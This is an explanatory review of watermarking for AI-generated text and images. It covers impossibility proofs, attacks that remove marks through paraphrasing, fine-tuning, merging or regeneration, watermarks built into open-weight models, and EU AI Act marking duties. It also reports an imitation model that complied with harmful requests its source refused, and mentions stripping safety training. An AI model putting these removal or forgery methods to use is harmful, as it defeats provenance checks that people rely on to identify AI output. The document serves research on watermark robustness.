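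An attack counted as successful if the final text scored below a threshold that roughly 2% of unmarked texts would exceed. On average, 26.1% of attacks succeeded. The figure rose to 36.4% when the attacker could see the detector's scores and keep the best version produced during the attack. Ten volunteers then reviewed a sample of the successes and judged about 60% of them worse than the original, which cut the average success rate to 10.5%.

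That average understates what a sensible attacker could do, because it gives equal weight to all 21 combinations of watermark and perturbation method, including some that never worked. The most effective combination, sentence rewriting against one of the watermarks, succeeded 75% of the time before human review and 49% after it, though the second figure is based on only 20 reviewed texts. Against Adaptive, the most resistant watermark, the highest success rate after review was 18%. Adaptive mainly marks tokens where the model has several plausible choices, but its texts averaged 16 grammatical errors, compared with about 4 in unmarked texts from the same model.

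Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that the attacker can always get from one good response to another. Suppose one good answer to a prompt is *Star Wars* and another is *The Lord of the Rings*. Turning one into the other through small edits would produce muddled blends that fail a strict quality bar. Good responses might then form separate groups that the attacker can't move between. Zhang and colleagues correctly argue that any prompt that allows a watermark must have many good responses, but those responses could still be in different groups.

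The attacker could allow temporary dips in quality or make larger edits, although larger edits are more likely to damage the text and fail the quality check. Even an attacker who never leaves an island can probably remove a watermark that is in the wording, because the same *Star Wars* story can be worded in a great many ways. A watermark in the choice of plot would be much harder to remove.

The 2025 experiments refute the claim that anyone with the tools of that time could reliably use this attack to remove watermarks without losing quality. They don't refute the theorem, which applies only if the walk mixes and the oracle is accurate. They also don't show that watermarks resist other attacks. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, a few rounds of ordinary paraphrasing removed most green-list watermarks, though there was no proof that it would.

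### Whether stronger models help the attacker

Zhang and colleagues expect the balance to shift further towards attackers. They argue that better models make better oracles for quality and perturbation, but do less to help developers hide a signal. They illustrate this with a thought experiment about a hash function that turns any text into an effectively random 256-bit number.

Suppose a prompt has N good responses. The attacker adds the condition that the response's 256-bit hash must be below 2^256/N. Each good response meets this condition with probability 1/N, so on average one does. When exactly one does, a model that finds it has no alternatives in which to hide a watermark. Each attempt has about a 37% chance that no response qualifies and a 26% chance that several do, so the attacker would try different random variations of the hash. The attacker doesn't know N, but could search for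 it.

In November 2023, Zhang and colleagues noted that models couldn't evaluate even simple hash functions and did worse with more conditions. The hash function remark is out of date, because current models can write and run code that computes a standard hash exactly. But finding a text with the right hash is much harder than computing the hash of a given text. A watermark with a false positive rate of one in 100 million needs at least 100 million good responses. If the prompt has 10^30 good responses, the condition has to exclude all but about one in 10^22 to leave too few for the watermark. A model working by trial and error would need around 10^22 drafts to find one that meets the condition. A hash with a simple structure might allow shortcuts, but the thought experiment as stated isn't a practical attack.

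The evidence on the quality oracle, which is a better test of the claim, is mixed. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that two reward models scored 94 and 95 on a public benchmark but had F1 scores of only 26 and 54 on their task, so a model that is good at judging answers in general can still be bad at judging these edits. They also acknowledge that cheap reasoning models could raise accuracy to the level the attack needs. Their judges date from early 2025 or before, and it would be surprising if today's much stronger models did no better.

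### Two other impossibility proofs

*Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (Sato, Takezawa and colleagues, 2023) proves a different result, which assumes that the watermark barely changes the meaning of the text. Its eraser replaces a marked text with the closest text that the unmarked model could have written. The true unmarked version is one such text, so the replacement is at least as close to the marked text as that version is. If quality changes only gradually with distance, the replacement lowers quality only slightly. The proof puts no limit on the computing power needed to find the closest text.

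The basic theorem also requires a detector that never flags text the unmarked model could write. Ordinary sampling gives almost any text some tiny probability, so real detectors can't meet that condition. A second version allows occasional false alarms, but its eraser needs the probabilities of the marked texts.

Sato and colleagues also show why they need the assumption about meaning. Their example has two prompts and three texts. Text A answers only the first prompt, B answers only the second, and C answers both. The unmarked model answers the first prompt with A and the second with B, while the marked model always answers with C. An eraser given only C can't determine whether to replace it with A or B. They conclude that a developer who wants an unbreakable watermark should have the model choose a different acceptable answer from the unmarked model's, and they suggest essay writing as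 a promising use. The attacker in *Watermarks in the Sand* knows the prompt and doesn't need to keep the meaning, so this defence works only if a series of small edits can't turn one good essay into another.

The proof in *CLUE-MARK* (Shehata, Kolluri and Saxena, 2024) assumes that the watermark is undetectable, meaning no efficient test can tell marked images from unmarked ones without the key. The attacker draws a new key and uses it to generate a new image for the same prompt. Without the keys, no efficient test can distinguish images made under the new key from those made under the old one, so Shehata and colleagues count them as equal in quality. If the original detector flags the new image, that is a false positive, because the image was made without the detector's key. Otherwise, the attacker has an equally good image without the original watermark.

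This argument doesn't require a random walk or a quality oracle, but the attacker must be able to run the image generator with a key they choose. A company can prevent that by keeping its model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can already run the generator, and can leave the key out.

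## Watermarking a model whose weights are public

None of the 2023 attacks needs the marked model's weights. Paraphrasing, image regeneration and the random walk all start from output the attacker already has, so they threaten closed models too. Publishing the weights adds three problems. Users can run the model without its sampler watermark. If the mark is in the weights, they can alter the weights. And anyone can download a capable unmarked model and use it instead of the marked one, or use it to rewrite the marked model's output. This last problem also affects companies that never release weights.

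A closed provider can watermark its models' text because it controls how they sample. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's distribution-preserving sampler watermark. Anthropic applies it to text that customers get through its own apps and through other companies' clouds, but concedes that a complete rewrite removes the mark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six older models also may not reliably mark their text when a customer changes sampling settings such as the temperature, which governs how random the word choice is. Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls all of the sampling code, so researchers have tried to move the mark into the weights.

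### Teaching a model to write marked text

In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 7B to imitate a copy of itself whose sampler added a watermark. One version of the model learned to match the copy's watermarked next-token probabilities, and another trained on 640,000 texts that the copy had written. Both then produced watermarked text with an ordinary sampler, at every temperature the team tried.

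With a green-list watermark whose lists depended on one preceding token, the first version's 200-token texts had a median p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁹. The sampler watermark itself reached 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, but both values are easily low enough for detection. When the lists depended on two preceding tokens, the student's median p-value was only 0.1, so the detector would miss most of its texts at any reasonable cut-off. Training for five times as long lowered it to 0.012. The two-token rule is probably harder to learn because it involves more patterns. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000 one-token contexts but about a billion two-token contexts. Weights-based marks therefore tend to use simple rules, which are easier for an outsider to work out.

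Fine-tuning the student on ordinary web text removed the learned watermark, and Gu and colleagues left that problem open. They suggested that such watermarks might still suit chat models, which users are less likely to fine-tune.

Imitation also lets an outsider forge a watermark. Gu and colleagues trained another model on marked answers from Llama 2-Chat. Llama 2-Chat refused every harmful request in their test, but the imitator complied with 71% of them, and its harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 on the Llama detector. They conclude that a watermark shouldn't be used to blame a particular model's developer. Gloaguen and colleagues consider forgery a minor issue for open weights, because users can get harmful marked text directly from the model by breaking its safety training.

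### Hiding the mark in an unknown direction

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, designed a watermark that users shouldn't be able to remove without ruining the model. Some models add a constant, called a bias, to each token's logit in the last layer. The watermark shifts every bias by an amount drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and the list of shifts is the secret key. Tokens with positive shifts become slightly more common in everything the model writes. To test a text, the detector adds up the shifts of the distinct tokens in it. The total should be near zero for ordinary text and grows with length for marked text.

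The proof treats the biases as a point in a space with n dimensions, one per token. The watermark moves the point a distance of about ε√n from its original position, and the attacker sees only where it ended up. To remove the mark, the attacker has to move the point a good part of the way back. But the proof assumes that the attacker has no idea which direction leads back, and in a space with so many dimensions, a blind step of length ℓ typically covers only about ℓ/√n of the distance in any given direction. The attacker therefore needs a step whose length is on the order of εn. Allowing for lucky guesses, the theorem states that the attacker will almost certainly fail with any change that leaves the biases within

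ε·n / √(log n)

of their original values. With 50,000 tokens, and ignoring constant factors, that is dozens of times the size of the change that added the mark. The theorem measures quality by the distance from the original biases, so a change that large counts as ruining the model.

Christ and colleagues' proof doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem of Zhang and colleagues, because they make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Zhang's attacker can recognise good text and find more of it, while Christ's knows only what it can learn about good text from the marked model. Christ and colleagues argue that any such proof has to limit the attacker's knowledge, since somebody who knew enough could train an unmarked model. That is true, but real attackers know far more than the proof assumes. They have human writing and other open models, and could use either to estimate which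 tokens the marked model overuses. The proof for text detection also assumes that the attacker changes only the last-layer biases, so it doesn't cover rewriting the output with a different model.

In tests on OPT-1.3B, the detector caught at least 80% of responses of about 300 tokens when ε was 0.5 or more. An attack on the larger OPT-6.7B added more random noise to its biases. When this noise was as strong as the watermark, detection stayed above 80% for ε of at least 0.6. When the noise was twice as strong as the watermark and ε was 1, the detector still caught at least half of the responses, but their quality score, assigned by a language model, fell to 0 out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text. These results fit the theorem, but adding random noise is about the least informed attack possible.

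A more basic difficulty is that Llama, Qwen and Mistral models have no output biases in the standard software library, as *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out. A developer would have to add them, and users could find and delete them. In the terms of the proof, every original bias is then zero, so the attacker knows the original values, which the theorem assumes are hidden.

### What ordinary modifications do

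Users of open models often modify them for reasons unrelated to watermarking. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore tested durability by applying common modifications to watermarked versions of Llama-2-7B and generating 100 texts of 200 tokens with each modified model. The table shows the share of texts that the detector identified as watermarked at a 5% false positive rate. GaussMark, in the last column, adds random noise to the model's existing weights, so it needs no extra biases.

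| Modification | Imitated green list | Noise on output biases | GaussMark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning on maths problems, 2,500 steps | 55% | 51% | 66% |

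With only 100 texts per figure, differences of a few points mean little, but the pattern is clear. Quantization and pruning, which deletes the less important weights, did little damage to the watermark because both are meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Merging with the unmarked original is a harsher test, but most users couldn't run it because a developer would normally keep that version private. Fine-tuning is the serious problem, and the figures for maths understate it, because the team measured detection on news text and the mark faded faster on maths itself.

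Fine-tuning didn't make the models' writing worse. For the imitated green list, perplexity fell from 6.6 to 5.5 after 2,500 steps on web text. Perplexity measures how poorly another model predicts the text, and a lower value usually means more fluent writing. Christ and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows little must sacrifice quality to remove the mark, but this trade-off disappears once the attacker has a supply of ordinary web text.

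Training a model for longer to imitate a watermark helps the watermark survive fine-tuning somewhat better. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model this way on about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector caught 63% of the model's output at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 47% after the shorter training. They doubt that the longer training is enough to withstand prolonged fine-tuning, and it would be expensive for a large model.

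### Marks that last longer

Xue and colleagues designed OpenMark to make the mark easier for a model to learn and harder to erase. It replaces the fixed green lists with a small neural network that selects which tokens to favour. This network trains alongside the language model, so that the pattern it produces is one the language model can learn. To resist fine-tuning, the training also simulates small weight changes in the direction that would erase the mark, and penalises the model if they weaken the mark much.

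On Llama 3 8B, OpenMark's detector caught 99% of texts from the unmodified model at a 5% false positive rate. It caught 70% after 300 steps of fine-tuning on maths problems and 37% after 1,500 steps, compared with 48% and 23% for the best earlier methods. But a 5% false positive rate is too high for most accusations, and at 1% OpenMark's detector caught 43% and 17%. This is real progress on durability, but a 17% detection rate is too low to be much use in accusing a particular person.

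Rewriting the output is an even easier attack than fine-tuning the model. When an unwatermarked 9-billion-parameter model paraphrased OpenMark's texts once, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 92% to 32%, a larger drop than 300 steps of fine-tuning caused. Three rounds of paraphrasing lowered it to 17%.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) puts the watermark in the matrix that turns the model's internal state into logits. The change to this matrix groups contexts roughly by meaning and favours a different set of tokens for each group. A paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, so it tends to keep the same favoured tokens. After one paraphrase, the detector identified 91% of texts from Llama-2-7B and 79% from Mistral-7B at a 1% false positive rate, compared with about 60% for an imitated green list.

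OpenStamp also survived quantization almost perfectly, but so did its main rivals, so a better test is fine-tuning on instructions, which developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant. After this fine-tuning, the detector caught every news text from Llama-2-7B but only 70% of its answers to instructions, which are what people would use such a model for. Detection of the imitated green list fell to 9%. In a longer run of fine-tuning on web text, every method's watermark became harder to detect, but OpenStamp's declined most slowly.

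Bakshi and colleagues also simulated an attacker who wipes the output layer and trains a new one. After 800 million tokens of training, perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. This attack requires a lot of training, but it is an odd choice, because ordinary fine-tuning weakens the mark with about 60 million tokens and preserves the rest of the layer's knowledge.

OpenStamp can't protect models that are already public, because the developer must keep the original output layer secret. Anyone who had both the original and marked versions of the layer could subtract one from the other and recover the mark. The detector also has no guaranteed false positive rate. It compares how likely a text is under the marked and unmarked models, and typical scores differ between human authors and between other AI models.

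The best-known weights-based watermark for images is Stable Signature. It is built into the decoder, the component that turns the generator's internal representation into pixels. Zhang and colleagues weakened the watermark by repainting patches of the image. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the decoder, so Stable Signature has the same durability problem as weights-based text watermarks. Xue and colleagues applied a different watermark to an open image generator and detected 90% of its images at a 1% false positive rate, but they tested the generator as released, before any modification.

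### What a removable mark is good for

Most people who use a model have no reason to hide that they use it. A mark in the weights will appear in their text without their having to install special sampling software. It can also help developers filter model output out of training data. Christ and colleagues cite the danger of model collapse, in which models deteriorate when trained on other models' output.

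Suppose that 10% of a collection of documents comes from a watermarked model. A detector that catches 92% of those documents and wrongly discards 1% of the others would cut that share to about 0.9%. This filtering would not require identifying individual authors, and its mistakes would remove only a little human text. If that 10% came from a fine-tuned copy of the model instead, and the detector caught 17% of it, the share would fall only to about 8.5%.

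Fine-tuned copies are common. Gloaguen and colleagues cite almost 200,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads, as evidence that people share and use edited models. A casual user who would never remove a watermark may well download a version in which someone else's fine-tuning has already weakened it.

This also weakens the argument that a removable mark makes misuse harder. Evading a closed model's mark requires rewriting every text, whereas one person can fine-tune an open model once and upload the result for others to use without having to remove the mark themselves. Determined misusers can more simply use a model that never had a mark. Even if every developer adopted a durable watermark tomorrow, the unmarked models already on people's computers would keep working. The mark would hinder these users only when new marked models were so much better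 that the old ones no longer met their needs.

The case for these watermarks depends on people who aren't trying to evade them. It is reasonable as long as nobody treats a missing watermark as proof of human authorship. Anthropic warns against that inference even for Claude.

### What EU law asks of open-weight developers

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

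AI systems released under an open-source licence remain fully subject to Article 50, according to the law firm William Fry. But the marking duty falls on AI systems, such as chatbots, and Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, reads general-purpose models as outside the article's scope. On that reading, a developer who only publishes weights doesn't have to mark anything, while a company that builds a chatbot on those weights does. The company can meet the duty with a sampler watermark, since its customers don't control the sampling, but this doesn't cover people who run the weights themselves.

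The details are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). The final text dates from 10 June (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Commission accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance, and about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, had signed it by the end of July.

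Signatories promise to watermark everything except very short text, and the code expressly includes free-form text of more than 200 tokens. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the first draft, from December 2025, suggested that open-weight developers encode marks in the weights during training. The final code only encourages model developers to watermark "at the model level", and it defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. It also describes model watermarking as happening while the system generates output, so a sampler watermark that users can switch off appears to qualify.

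The code normally requires signatories to forbid users to strip metadata marks, which are signed labels attached to a file. For open-source systems and models, Bontcheva and colleagues consider it enough for the documentation to mention keeping the marks as good practice. Signatories also agree not to offer or promote tools for circumventing marks. The code makes an allowance for models that run on a user's own machine, where the key that signs the metadata can't be kept secret. It has no equivalent clause on the secrecy of a watermark in the weights, although OpenStamp depends on keeping the original weights private.
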